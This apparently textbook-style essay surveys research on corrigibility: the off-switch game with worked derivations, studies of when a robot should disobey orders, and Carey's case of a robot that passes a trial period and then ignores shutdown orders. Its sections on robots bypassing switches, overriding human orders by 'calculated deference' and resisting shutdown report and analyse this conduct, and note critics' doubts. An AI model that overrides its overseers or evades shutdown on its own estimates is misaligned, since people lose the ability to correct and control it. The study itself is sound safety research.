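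Their test was a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, with spinach, tomatoes and bread. H has a recipe in mind but can't or won't name it, and the team scores only if it completes that recipe. Both players can chop and slice, but only R can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In the simplest case, H wants soup, which contains no spinach, but R initially believes she wants salad, which does. On the second turn, H waits.

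An R that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that H acts as if R already knew the recipe, so her waiting doesn't correct its belief. A pragmatic R reasons that an H who wanted salad would have added the spinach. As an invented example, suppose R gives salad an 80 percent chance and soup a 20 percent chance, and expects H to wait 5 percent of the time if she wants salad and 60 percent of the time if she wants soup. After she waits, the probability of soup is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 75 percent. H acts the same way in both cases, but only the pragmatic R makes the soup.

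With four recipes, all equally likely at first, the share of games in which the team cooked the right one was as follows:

| How rational H is | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic H and pragmatic R |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, H's actions are so erratic that neither method does much better than picking a recipe at random, which would be right 25 percent of the time. At β = 2.5, the new method does about as well as the old one does with a perfectly rational H.

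The comparison changes H's policy and R's interpretation together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The results are also for the best case, in which the simulated H behaves exactly as R's model predicts and R has the right value of β. If a real cook waits because she is distracted, a pragmatic R will interpret the wait as a message. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* includes no human subjects, and its evidence that people behave as R's model assumes comes from earlier studies of people teaching each other. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) addressed the problem of a robot that has the wrong model of the human it learns from.

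Even a deliberately simple H is easier to learn from if R makes the right allowance for noise. In the navigation task, Hadfield-Menell varied the β that R attributed to a teaching H and found that regret was lowest at an intermediate value. R learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects H to act randomly, but if it expects H to act perfectly, many values of θ would lead to the same path, and H cannot show R which one is hers.

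### When H and R use different codes

Teaching works only if both sides interpret an action in the same way, and the mathematics often allows several interpretations. Fisac and colleagues give an example in which H can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Either button can stand for either object, as long as both players use the same convention. People tend to settle on the one that seems natural, with blue meaning blue, but R can't identify that convention from the model alone.

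The players can also get stuck without any convention. Hadfield-Menell proves this with a case in which H demonstrates a task on a map without lava, where more than one route is equally good. Later, R must choose between an area with lava and an area without it, and H is equally likely to favor either. She could use her choice of route to tell R which she prefers. But if she chooses at random and R ignores the route, neither can do better by changing alone, because R would miss any signal she sent and can learn nothing from a random choice. Both would do better with a shared convention. If H used one convention while R used the opposite one, R would enter the lava exactly when she wanted it to stay out.

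Hadfield-Menell described the extreme case to Filan, in which a person showing a robot around a maze ignores the maze and uses left and right turns to spell out her whole reward function in binary. She could tell the robot almost anything this way. But if the robot decoded the turns differently, there would be no limit to how badly it might behave, and with many codes a small mismatch could make it minimize what she wanted. Plain imitation carries much less information, but it relies only on people mostly doing what they want and making their worst mistakes least often.

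## 2016–2017: The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell presented the off-switch game on June 8, 2016, almost twelve weeks before CHAI opened. He spoke at the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, which MIRI ran in Berkeley with the Future of Humanity Institute. CHAI announced its launch on August 29 in *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The paper went online in November, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published it in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The June talk already contained early forms of the main results, so the idea and its first proofs are older than the founding grant.

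Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that the paper had two sources. One was the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues, whose ideas the group wanted to translate into an assistance game. The other was Russell's discussions of existential risk with AI researchers, who often brought up the ability to turn a system off. The group thought these researchers were missing a fairly clear point, that a machine has an incentive to avoid shutdown. In his talk slides, *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell gave the researchers' view to a fictional skeptic called Sarah, who isn't worried about advanced AI because people can just turn it off.

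### Correctable and useful

The goal described in the talk was a robot that is both corrigible and "functional", meaning able to do nontrivial tasks. A machine that switches itself off immediately is corrigible but useless.

These properties conflict because a designer chooses the robot's reward function before she knows whether she will want to turn the robot off. If she did know, she wouldn't need an off switch. An ordinary reward function commits her in advance to a preference about shutdown, which gives the robot a reason either to disable the switch or to press it itself, as in the shutdown problem.

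Hadfield-Menell considered and rejected several repairs. The designer could penalize the robot for shutting itself down, but she would have to list every bad action that needs a penalty. She could make the robot believe that shutdown always comes at the right moment, but either that would be true and nobody would need the switch, or the robot would have a wrong model of the world. She could make the robot indifferent to shutdown, as Soares and colleagues had proposed, but then it would have no reason to keep the switch working. He instead proposed dropping the fixed reward function and having the robot play an assistance game.

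### Moves and payoffs

In the published version, R has an action in mind. The action is worth *U* to H, compared with R being off, which counts as 0. H knows *U*, but she can't write down her utility function correctly, so R has only a belief about *U*. R moves first and has three options:

- R can act at once and bypass H. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- R can wait. It tells H what it would like to do, and H either lets it go ahead or presses the switch.
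- R can switch itself off.

Both players get the same payoff:

| R's move | If H would press the switch | If H would let R go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the game, R decides whether H can use the switch, which may seem odd. When Filan raised this, Hadfield-Menell answered that the purpose was to understand a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model needed an option with no oversight. If R always had to wait, there would be no decision to analyze.

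Let π(*U*) be the probability that H lets the action go ahead when it is worth *U*. Waiting is then worth the average of π(*U*) × *U* over R's belief, written E[π(*U*) *U*]. Without H, the best R can do is act if the average of *U* is positive and switch off if it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference Δ (delta):

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Δ compares waiting with the better of R's other two moves, so if Δ is positive, R does best by waiting rather than disabling the switch or turning itself off.

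### A human who never makes a mistake

Suppose H is perfectly rational, so she lets the action go ahead if *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch if *U* is negative. Compared with acting at once, waiting gives the same result for a good action and 0 instead of a loss for a bad one. The average gain is the loss avoided:

E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)

Compared with switching off, waiting gives the same result for a bad action and a benefit instead of 0 for a good one. The average gain is:

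E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0)

Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, so R never does worse by leaving the switch alone. If R assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly best. This is Theorem 1, the paper's central result.

As an invented example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because H allows the good action and stops the bad one. Δ is therefore 4, the expected loss that H prevents.

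A standard theorem of decision theory gives the same result. A person who can look at free evidence before deciding never expects to do worse by looking, since she can always ignore it. In the off-switch game, R can learn whether *U* is positive or negative by waiting for H's choice. R needs no respect for H's wishes beyond its objective of serving her, and it need not be very unsure. If the bad case had a probability of only 0.01, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so R would still wait, though Δ would be just 0.2.

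### The same switch pressed at random

The proof needs H's choice to depend on *U*. Suppose the switch is pressed with a fixed probability *q* whether the action is good or bad, so a press gives R no information about *U*. Waiting is then worth (1 − *q*) × E[*U*]. This is a weighted average of E[*U*] and 0, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. In the example, a switch that goes off half the time makes waiting worth 2, so R would do better to act and get 4, even though it is just as uncertain as before.

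Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the shutdown problem studied by Soares and colleagues is essentially this case, because its model gives the probability of a press without connecting it to whether the agent's plan is good. Waiting can then at best tie with another move, which is why Soares and colleagues reached only indifference. Hadfield-Menell also told Filan he thought the two papers had similar models of the world but different assumptions about the agent's beliefs, since the agent in the earlier paper can't learn anything more about utility.

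R's uncertainty is also necessary. Corollary 1 covers an R that believes it knows *U* exactly. If *U* is positive, pressing the switch can only make things worse, so Δ is −*U* × (1 − π(*U*)). If *U* is negative, letting R go ahead can only make things worse, so Δ is *U* × π(*U*). (The published formula swaps these two cases, but the conclusion holds.) Neither expression can be above zero, and each equals zero only if H is certain to choose correctly. An R that is certain of *U* is therefore indifferent between deferring to a perfect H and bypassing it, and has a reason to bypass any other H. This holds whether or not R's certainty is justified, because Δ depends on what R believes.

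### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose that in the example H makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

8 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

Acting is still worth 4, so R waits only if *e* is below one third. Waiting is worth 6.8 if H errs 10 percent of the time and 2 if she chooses at random.

R's demands rise sharply as it becomes more confident. The good outcome is worth 10 in every row below.

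| Chance the action is bad | Loss if it is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect H | R waits only if H errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1% | 500 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 34% |

When R is 99 percent sure that its action is good and a mistake would cost 20, H has to be right more than 98 percent of the time for R to wait. But the size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. As the last row shows, an R that is 99 percent sure will still defer to a fairly unreliable H if a mistake would be disastrous.

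Equivalently, an R inclined to act waits only if a press of the switch would make stopping the better choice. In the first row, suppose H errs 20 percent of the time. She presses the switch for a good action with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and for a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After a press, the action is therefore equally likely to be worth +10 or −20, an expected worth of −5, so R does better to stop. If H errs 40 percent of the time, the action still has a 73 percent chance of being good after a press and an expected worth of 1.8, so R does better to act without waiting for her.

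### The formula for a bell-shaped belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the case in which R's belief about *U* is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma). Their Theorem 2 gives Δ for any smooth pattern of human choices:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of H's policy, or how quickly the probability that she allows the action rises as the action gets better. A correction is a choice by H that overrides R's best guess. If μ is positive, R's best guess is to act, and H corrects it by pressing the off switch. If μ is negative, R's best guess is to switch off, and H corrects it by letting the action go ahead.

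The proof uses the fact that, when *U* is normally distributed, E[*U* *f*(*U*)] equals μ × E[*f*(*U*)] + σ² × E[*f*′(*U*)] for any smooth function *f*. Setting *f* to π gives the value of waiting. If μ is positive, acting is worth μ, and subtracting this from the value of waiting leaves σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − μ × (1 − E[π(*U*)]), where 1 − E[π(*U*)] is the probability that H presses the switch. If μ is negative, R's best alternative to waiting is worth 0, and the same steps work.

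The term with |μ| is what R would expect to lose if H overrode it at random. The other term is what R gains because H's choices depend on *U*. If the average slope is negative, meaning H tends to stop better actions more often, R never waits.

A perfectly rational H with μ = 1 and σ = 2 provides an easy check. H's policy jumps from 0 to 1 at *U* = 0, so its average slope is the height of the bell curve at 0, about 0.176. The gain is 4 × 0.176 = 0.704. The probability that *U* is negative, and therefore that H corrects R, is about 0.309, so Δ is 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.40. Calculating Δ directly gives the same result, since waiting is worth about 1.40 and acting is worth 1.

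With the same mean and H, Δ falls to 0.08 when σ is 1 and to 0.004 when σ is 0.5. Δ stays above zero by Theorem 1, but at 0.004 almost any human error, or almost any loss of utility from asking, would make R act alone.

For mistaken humans the paper uses a noisily rational H, with π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)). Here β works in the opposite direction from the β in the kitchen experiment, so that 0 means perfectly rational and larger values mean noisier. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the results are:

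| β | Chance that H stops an action worth −2 | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.79 | −0.21 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the break-even points as a curve, which has a simple formula, β = σ² / (2|μ|). Suppose μ is positive, and compare an action worth +*u* with one worth −*u*. R's belief makes the good one more likely by a factor of exp(2μ*u*/σ²), and a press makes the bad one more likely by a factor of exp(*u*/β). If β is below σ²/(2μ), the press outweighs the belief for every *u*, and R should accept it. The noise R can tolerate therefore quadruples when σ doubles and halves when μ doubles.

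In the June talk, Hadfield-Menell also considered an H who is wrong about her own preferences rather than noisy, so that she applies the wrong cutoff every time. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, if she stops everything worth less than 2, Δ is about 0.01 and R waits, but only barely. If she stops everything worth less than 3, Δ is about −0.36 and R acts. If she instead stops only actions worth less than −2, Δ is about 0.19. An R that expects its action to be good risks little by consulting an H who is too permissive, because she mostly lets it do what it would have done anyway.

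### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, so σ is low. Its driving may be faulty, but a toddler could hardly identify the problem or respond to it properly, so β is high. If the trip has a mean worth of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, the car will wait only for a passenger whose β is below 0.05. They note that the objection is to the toddler's limited reasoning and clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

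Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a similar case in which the passenger is an adult. Someone who has to take over a self-driving car at short notice needs time to work out what is happening, and until then may drive worse than the car would by acting on its best guess.

These cases make it reasonable for R to ignore some people some of the time, but R makes that judgment from its own estimates of σ, μ and β. If R wrongly classed a competent adult with the toddler, it would ignore her for the same reason. Filan called this "calculated deference" and said it made him nervous, because R might be wrong about what he wanted and some mistakes can't be undone. He would have preferred a robot that did as he asked even when it thought the request was a bad idea.

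### How much doubt to build in

Since Δ grows with σ, a designer might try to make R safer by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by modeling a designer who programs R for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how *U* varies between customers, and each customer can give R a noisy signal of their own *U*. The designer can make R less certain by programming it to treat that signal as less reliable than it is.

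The extra doubt increased R's incentive to wait and made it easier to switch off, but R was most valuable to customers when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Excess doubt reduced that value more when R had more actions to choose from, and the paper concludes that oversight is likely to be harder to arrange as a machine's decisions become more complex.

If R had only one possible action and H were perfect, extra doubt would do no harm, because R would wait in any case and H would decide correctly. But R also has to choose what to propose, and too much doubt can make it choose badly. Suppose customers value vacuuming at 5 and window cleaning at 4 on average, and one customer's signal puts window cleaning at 9. If the signal deserves a weight of one half, R should estimate 6.5 for the windows and offer to clean them. An R that gives the signal a weight of only one tenth estimates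 4.5 and offers to vacuum. The customer accepts because vacuuming is better than nothing and the off switch only lets her reject a proposal, not ask for a better one, so she ends up 1.5 worse off on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also write more broadly that systems that let people turn them off are likely to produce less value. Their simulation supports the narrower claim that R loses value only when the designer gives it more doubt than the evidence justifies. Up to that point, extra doubt makes R both more useful and easier to switch off. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

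### What the model leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple game that stands in for many more complicated situations. They said the situations represented by the off-switch game could involve several people, several machines, long interactions, deception and physical force, none of which the game contains. They expected the main lesson to carry over, but proved it only for a single decision with one human and one robot. For future work, they suggested adding a utility penalty for disabling the switch, more options for the robot, a second human, and human uncertainty about the robot's plans.

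They also wanted to study whether R would try to manipulate H, since she is its source of information about utility. They expected the link with the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead her about her preferences. This is a conjecture, because R has no move in the game that could change what H believes. The game also has no penalty for waiting. If asking H carried a penalty of 0.3 for the time or attention it takes, the R that is 99 percent sure would stop asking even a perfect H, because asking gains it only 0.2.

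Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that H knows exactly what the action is worth to her. In a footnote, they point out that an off switch can be useful even if R knows H's utility function perfectly, because H may know something about the world that R doesn't and may see that R's plan would be disastrous. They don't model the reverse case, in which R knows facts that H doesn't. Later researchers studied situations in which each player sees only part of the facts.

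When Filan asked in 2021 whether the paper had persuaded the people it was meant for, Hadfield-Menell answered, "Not really." He thought many of the critics had been worried about research funding, which had collapsed when AI failed to live up to the hype of the 1980s, and had since turned to complaints about existing systems. He didn't blame the argument, and he thought the paper and others like it had arguably helped make existential risk less taboo among AI researchers. He recommended a long blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks as a considered reply from the other side.

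### Dropping the bell curve

Theorem 1 holds for any belief R might have, but Theorem 2 requires that belief to be a normal distribution, and most of the results about human error also assume a noisily rational H. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) objected that neither assumption is usually realistic. It also argued that the original analysis wasn't fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and the H of Theorem 2 makes mistakes. The paper grew out of a workshop in a MIRI-supported series and was published at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Melbourne in August 2017.

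They saw uncertainty as one of four proposed routes to corrigibility. The others were to make an agent indifferent to shutdown, to keep it from ever learning that shutdown is possible, and to make it prefer shutdown, so that it turns itself off as soon as it can do harm. They also emphasized that the game covers any decision an agent could pass to a person, with or without a switch. In stock trades that take milliseconds, for example, a person might decide badly because she can't process the data in time.

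Wängberg and colleagues made H rational again by representing her mistakes as changes in her goals. Suppose H has two choices and picks the better one with probability *p*. She then behaves exactly like a rational player who has H's real utility function with probability *p* and the opposite one otherwise. This works because, with only two choices, failing to pick the better one means picking the worse one. The opposite utility function is a mathematical convenience and doesn't imply that people who make mistakes are hostile.

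An imaginary player called Nature now makes two random moves before R does. One decides whether the action is good or bad, and the other decides whether H will judge it correctly. R sees neither move, so it could be in any of four situations:

| The action is | H judges it | If R waits, H | R receives | Interests of R and the substitute H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Correctly | Lets it go ahead | The gain | The same |
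| Good | Wrongly | Presses the switch | 0 | Opposed |
| Bad | Correctly | Presses the switch | 0 | The same |
| Bad | Wrongly | Lets it go ahead | The loss | Opposed |

Averaging over the four situations gives the value of each move. Switching off is worth 0, and acting is worth the average of *U*. Waiting is worth:

P(good) × P(H is right | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(H is wrong | bad) × average loss

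Wängberg and colleagues concluded that R's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, how reliably H allows good actions, and how reliably H stops bad ones. (Their printed theorem has an error in one term, but the proof gives the version above.) R should act without asking when it would lose more from H stopping good actions than it would save from H stopping bad ones.

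Separating H's two kinds of mistake is an improvement on a single error rate. In the example with +10 and −20, the good case adds 8 to the average and the bad case subtracts 4, so acting immediately is worth 4. If H lets through 90 percent of bad actions but never stops a good one, waiting is worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4, so R waits. If H stops every bad action but also 60 percent of the good ones, waiting is worth only 3.2, so R acts. As with the wrong cutoffs in the June talk, R defers more readily to a careless overseer than to an overcautious one.

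But five numbers aren't always enough. The formula multiplies an average error rate by an average gain or loss, which is correct only if H's chance of error doesn't depend on the size of the gain or loss. This isn't true of the noisily rational H, who makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Suppose the bad case is equally likely to be a loss of 1 or a loss of 39, which still averages 20. H allows the action 40 percent of the time when the loss is 1 and never when it is 39, so her average error rate with bad actions is 20 percent. She also stops 45 percent of good actions. By the formula, waiting is worth 4.4 − 0.8 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 that R gets by acting. The correct value is 4.4 − 0.04 = 4.36, so R should wait. To get this right for every pattern of human error, R has to weight each mistake by the utility it loses, which means calculating E[π(*U*) *U*] directly.

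## 2017: When a robot should disobey

The off-switch game ends after one decision and takes R's doubts about H as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) replaced that decision with a long series of orders, from which R has to work out what H wants. The paper went online in May 2017 and appeared at the same IJCAI conference as the off-switch game.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" argues that they should not always be. A self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child. The idea was not new. In 1970, designers of "Do What I Mean" software were already trying to correct programmers' mistakes by guessing what they had intended. Other researchers later built a remote pointer that smooths out the jitter from a slow network by showing the path the user probably meant. Both systems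 depart from a person's literal instructions to try to do what the person wants.

### Orders that R may ignore

Milli and colleagues called their model a supervision POMDP. At each step H orders an action, and R then takes either that action or a different one. Only R's action changes the world and earns a reward. As in the assistance game, H and R share a reward that R can't see, and only H knows θ.

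H has a smaller role in a supervision POMDP than in the assistance game. Her order depends only on the current state and θ, so she doesn't teach R or adjust to what it has learned. R has more power than in the off-switch game, where H's decision is final once R has chosen to wait. Here, R acts after receiving the order and can disobey it.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of an action, such as how long a route takes. The parameter θ lists the weight H puts on each feature. H is noisily rational, and a larger β means a noisier H, as in the off-switch paper.

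For most of the analysis, Milli and colleagues assumed that each step was independent of the one before. R's choice at one step then has no effect on later ones, so R can't do lasting damage or escape future orders. R also gets the same evidence about θ whether or not it obeys. This assumption makes the mathematics much easier, but it removes the incentive to tamper with an off switch, which was the problem that started this line of research.

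They measured R's behavior in two ways:

- Obedience is the probability that R carries out H's order.
- The autonomy advantage is the expected reward from R's action minus the expected reward from the action H ordered.

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. If another robot's advantage is negative, H would be better off with the obedient one.

### An order worth overriding

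In an invented example, R drives H to work each morning by either a fast toll road or a slow free road. If H cares mainly about speed, the toll road is worth 2 more to her than the free one. If she cares mainly about money, the free road is worth 2 more. R starts by thinking the two cases are equally likely. With β = 2, H orders the road she prefers 73 percent of the time, so each order for the toll road multiplies R's odds that she cares mainly about speed by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each order for the free road divides them by the same number.

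| Morning | H orders | Chance that H cares about speed, after the order | R takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toll road | 73% | Toll road |
| 2 | Toll road | 88% | Toll road |
| 3 | Toll road | 95% | Toll road |
| 4 | Free road | 88% | Toll road |

R overrides the fourth order. The order lowered R's confidence from 95 to 88 percent, but the toll road is still worth 1.5 more on average.

After many mornings, R is practically certain what H prefers, but H still names the wrong road 27 percent of the time. R's obedience therefore settles at 73 percent, and its autonomy advantage at 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 per trip. If H is noisier, with β = 4, she names the wrong road 38 percent of the time. R's eventual advantage rises to about 0.76, but R needs roughly four times as many mornings to become equally sure of her preference.

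### The price of blind obedience

Milli and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. R can outperform a blindly obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying, because the two robots get the same reward whenever R obeys. The optimal R keeps a probability distribution over θ, updates it after each order and acts on its average, the posterior mean. The average is enough because the reward is a weighted sum, so an action's expected reward depends only on the expected weights. This robot's expected reward is never lower than a blindly obedient robot's, since it could always follow the order.

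The optimal R is blindly obedient exactly when H is perfectly rational. If H never makes a mistake, each order rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. The ordered action is then best under every remaining θ, and therefore best on average across them, so R obeys. If H does make mistakes, R's estimate still approaches the true θ, provided that R initially gave it some probability, so R will eventually recognize some of her orders as errors.

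Any robot whose estimate converges on the true θ eventually gains the largest possible autonomy advantage. It then takes the best action whatever H orders, so it obeys only when H orders that action. The maximum advantage is higher when H's orders are worse, because the robot has more errors to correct.

Milli and colleagues illustrated this with simulations in which R chose among 10 actions with 10 features and β was 2. They drew θ and the features at random from normal distributions. Over 100 orders, R's advantage rose toward the maximum while its obedience fell toward the share of orders that were optimal. By a rough calculation from these settings, H orders the best action about half the time, so an R that had learned θ would disobey about half of her orders. When they varied β from 1 to 10, R's eventual advantage was larger with a noisier H but took longer to reach, as in the commuting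 example. They also published a notebook for repeating every experiment.

Few people would buy a robot that ignored half of their orders, even if it could show that its disobedience left them better off. Milli and colleagues were hesitant for a different reason. Their results assume that R has the right model of H, but they thought any model of human preferences and behavior would almost certainly be wrong somewhere. When the model is wrong, they wrote, the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret".

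### A robot that starts out obedient

Calculating a full posterior can take a lot of computation in a complex environment, so Milli and colleagues compared it with estimates that are easier to compute. They preferred the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that would have made H's orders so far most probable, regardless of R's prior beliefs.

This matters most at the beginning. Suppose that, before the first trip, R is 90 percent sure that H cares about money, and she orders the toll road. After the order, a robot that acts on the posterior mean puts the chance that she cares about speed at only 23 percent, so it takes the free road and disobeys her first order. A maximum-likelihood robot obeys, because it considers only how likely each preference makes her order, and a preference for speed makes it more likely.

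In general, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys H's first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. For any such robot to follow an order, some θ has to make that action the best one. If there is such a θ, multiplying all its weights by a large enough number makes a noisily rational H almost certain to give that order. The most likely θ must therefore give the order a probability of more than one half. An action that H would order more than half the time is also the best action under that θ, so R takes it. (The probability keeps rising as the weights grow, so there is no maximum unless the designer caps their size.)

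The guarantee covers only the first order, and only if some θ can explain it. Milli and colleagues call orders that no θ can explain "dominated". Suppose cup size is the only feature R uses to evaluate coffee. A positive weight makes the large cup best and a negative weight makes the small one best, so R will never follow an order for a medium. In their example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and R never takes the middle one for the same reason.

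The maximum-likelihood robot is also unaffected by a wrong β. H's choices depend only on θ divided by β, so if R uses twice the true β, it estimates every weight at twice the size. This doesn't change how R ranks the actions, so R makes the same choice. The proof assumes that a most likely θ exists without the cap, but there is none after one order and there may be none for several more.

The posterior mean has no such protection, because a wrong β changes how much H's orders count against the prior. In the example with the 90 percent prior, suppose H orders the toll road three mornings in a row. With the correct β of 2, R now puts the chance that she cares about speed at 69 percent and takes the toll road. If R wrongly believes that β is 4, it puts the chance at only 33 percent and still takes the free road on the third morning. The robot that is optimal with a perfect model can therefore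 be the less reliable choice when the model is imperfect.

Later work showed that this protection is narrow. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a wrong β is the only error in the noisily rational model that still lets a learner rank all policies correctly. A wrong assumption about how much H discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, can make the ranking wrong.

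*Human irrationality* (2021) simulates an H who makes a different kind of mistake. In one example, a short-sighted H walks to a nearby reward because she can't see as far as a better one. A learner that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the nearby reward is worth about as much as the distant one, or more. Across the experiments, when H was irrational in some other way, the learner's inferences were far worse if it assumed noisy rationality than if it modeled her irrationality correctly. R therefore needs a correct model of the kind of mistakes people make, even if its estimate of how often they make them is wrong.

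### Missing and extra features

R can also be wrong about what H might care about. Milli and colleagues tested this with a maximum-likelihood robot whose model contained from 1 to 20 features, while the true reward depended on 10.

When R's model had extra features, R was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model. It still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the maximum advantage, because it could learn that the irrelevant features had no weight. When the model was missing features, R was less obedient than it should have been. Its autonomy advantage could then be negative, meaning H would have been better off with a robot that followed every order.

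The commuting example shows why. Suppose H orders the free road on the fourth morning because it passes a pharmacy and she needs to pick up medicine. R has no feature for pharmacies, so it treats the order as a mistake and takes the toll road. More orders won't solve the problem, because no value of θ in R's model represents wanting to stop at a pharmacy. If R had a feature for pharmacies, it would have a second explanation for the order and more reason to obey.

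The problem is extreme when there is only one feature. Only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can ever be best, so R refuses the other eight of the ten possible orders regardless of what H wants.

Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of giving R too many features. The simulation supports this only up to a point, because it tested models with irrelevant features and models missing relevant ones, but none with both problems. A real designer could easily add a hundred features and still leave out the pharmacy.

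### A trial period of ten orders

Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for R to detect that its model is missing something. R begins with a burn-in period, ten orders long in the simulation, in which it obeys every order. For each one, R computes what it would have done if that order had been its first. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should agree with H nearly every time, as long as dominated orders are rare. If R agrees noticeably less often, it treats its model as wrong and obeys H from then on. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate of θ.

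In the simulation, robots with missing features did better with the check than without it, and robots with no missing features did just as well after the trial period as before. The check depends on the maximum-likelihood robot obeying first orders. Milli and colleagues knew of no equally simple test for the optimal robot.

R can notice a missing feature only if H gives an order that no θ in R's model can explain. With ten randomly generated actions and nine features, every action is the best one for some θ, so R won't notice that it lacks one of the ten features. This probably does little harm in the simulation, since nine of the ten features are enough for a good estimate of the reward. It would do more harm if the missing feature were the most important one.

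The simulation also makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because every feature varies at every step. R doesn't repeat the check later, so if H visits the pharmacy only once a month, R may see ten ordinary commutes, pass the check and override her the first time she needs medicine.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described a robot that passes the trial period perfectly despite a programming error. The error makes R treat a better and a worse action as the same action, and R always performs the worse one when left to itself. During the trial period, H keeps ordering the better action, and R records each order as matching its prediction. Once the period ends, R performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, R will permanently ignore the order to shut down. Carey used a version of the same model to argue against relying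 on this approach for shutdown, and also pointed out that R is guaranteed to do at least as well as a blindly obedient robot only if its posterior is correct.

### Obedience for now

In the long term, Milli and colleagues wanted robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders. Until then, they thought it crucial that robots err on the side of obedience and that designers choose methods that still work when the robot's model of the human is wrong.

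The theorems support the long-term aim, since they prove that a blindly obedient robot does worse than it could whenever people make mistakes and R understands them well enough. They don't show how much worse it would do in practice. The experiments used a simulated H instead of people, and it behaved as R's model predicted, apart from errors that the experimenters introduced. The advice for the meantime rests on the experiments with missing features, which are just as artificial. But it needs less support, because an overly obedient robot does no worse than the person giving the orders.

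Researchers disagreed about whether R should judge orders at all. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over treating a shutdown instruction as evidence, citing Milli and colleagues for the view that this is desirable and Carey for the view that it is a flaw.

### How people react to a refusal

In the supervision POMDP, H keeps giving orders the same way no matter how often R overrides her. A real person might lose trust in the robot and stop using it. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how trust changes after a refusal, using a firefighting game of about 20 minutes. Each of the 38 players searched a building with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others.

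Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was getting someone else out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players got only the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. In both groups the robot became available again after 30 seconds. The players rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

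| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but players who received it had almost completely regained their trust by the end, when the difference between the groups was statistically significant. A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gave a less clear result. Trust fell by 6.35 points without an explanation and by 5.79 points with one. Webb and colleagues emphasize that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are so close that the questionnaire provides little evidence that explaining helped.

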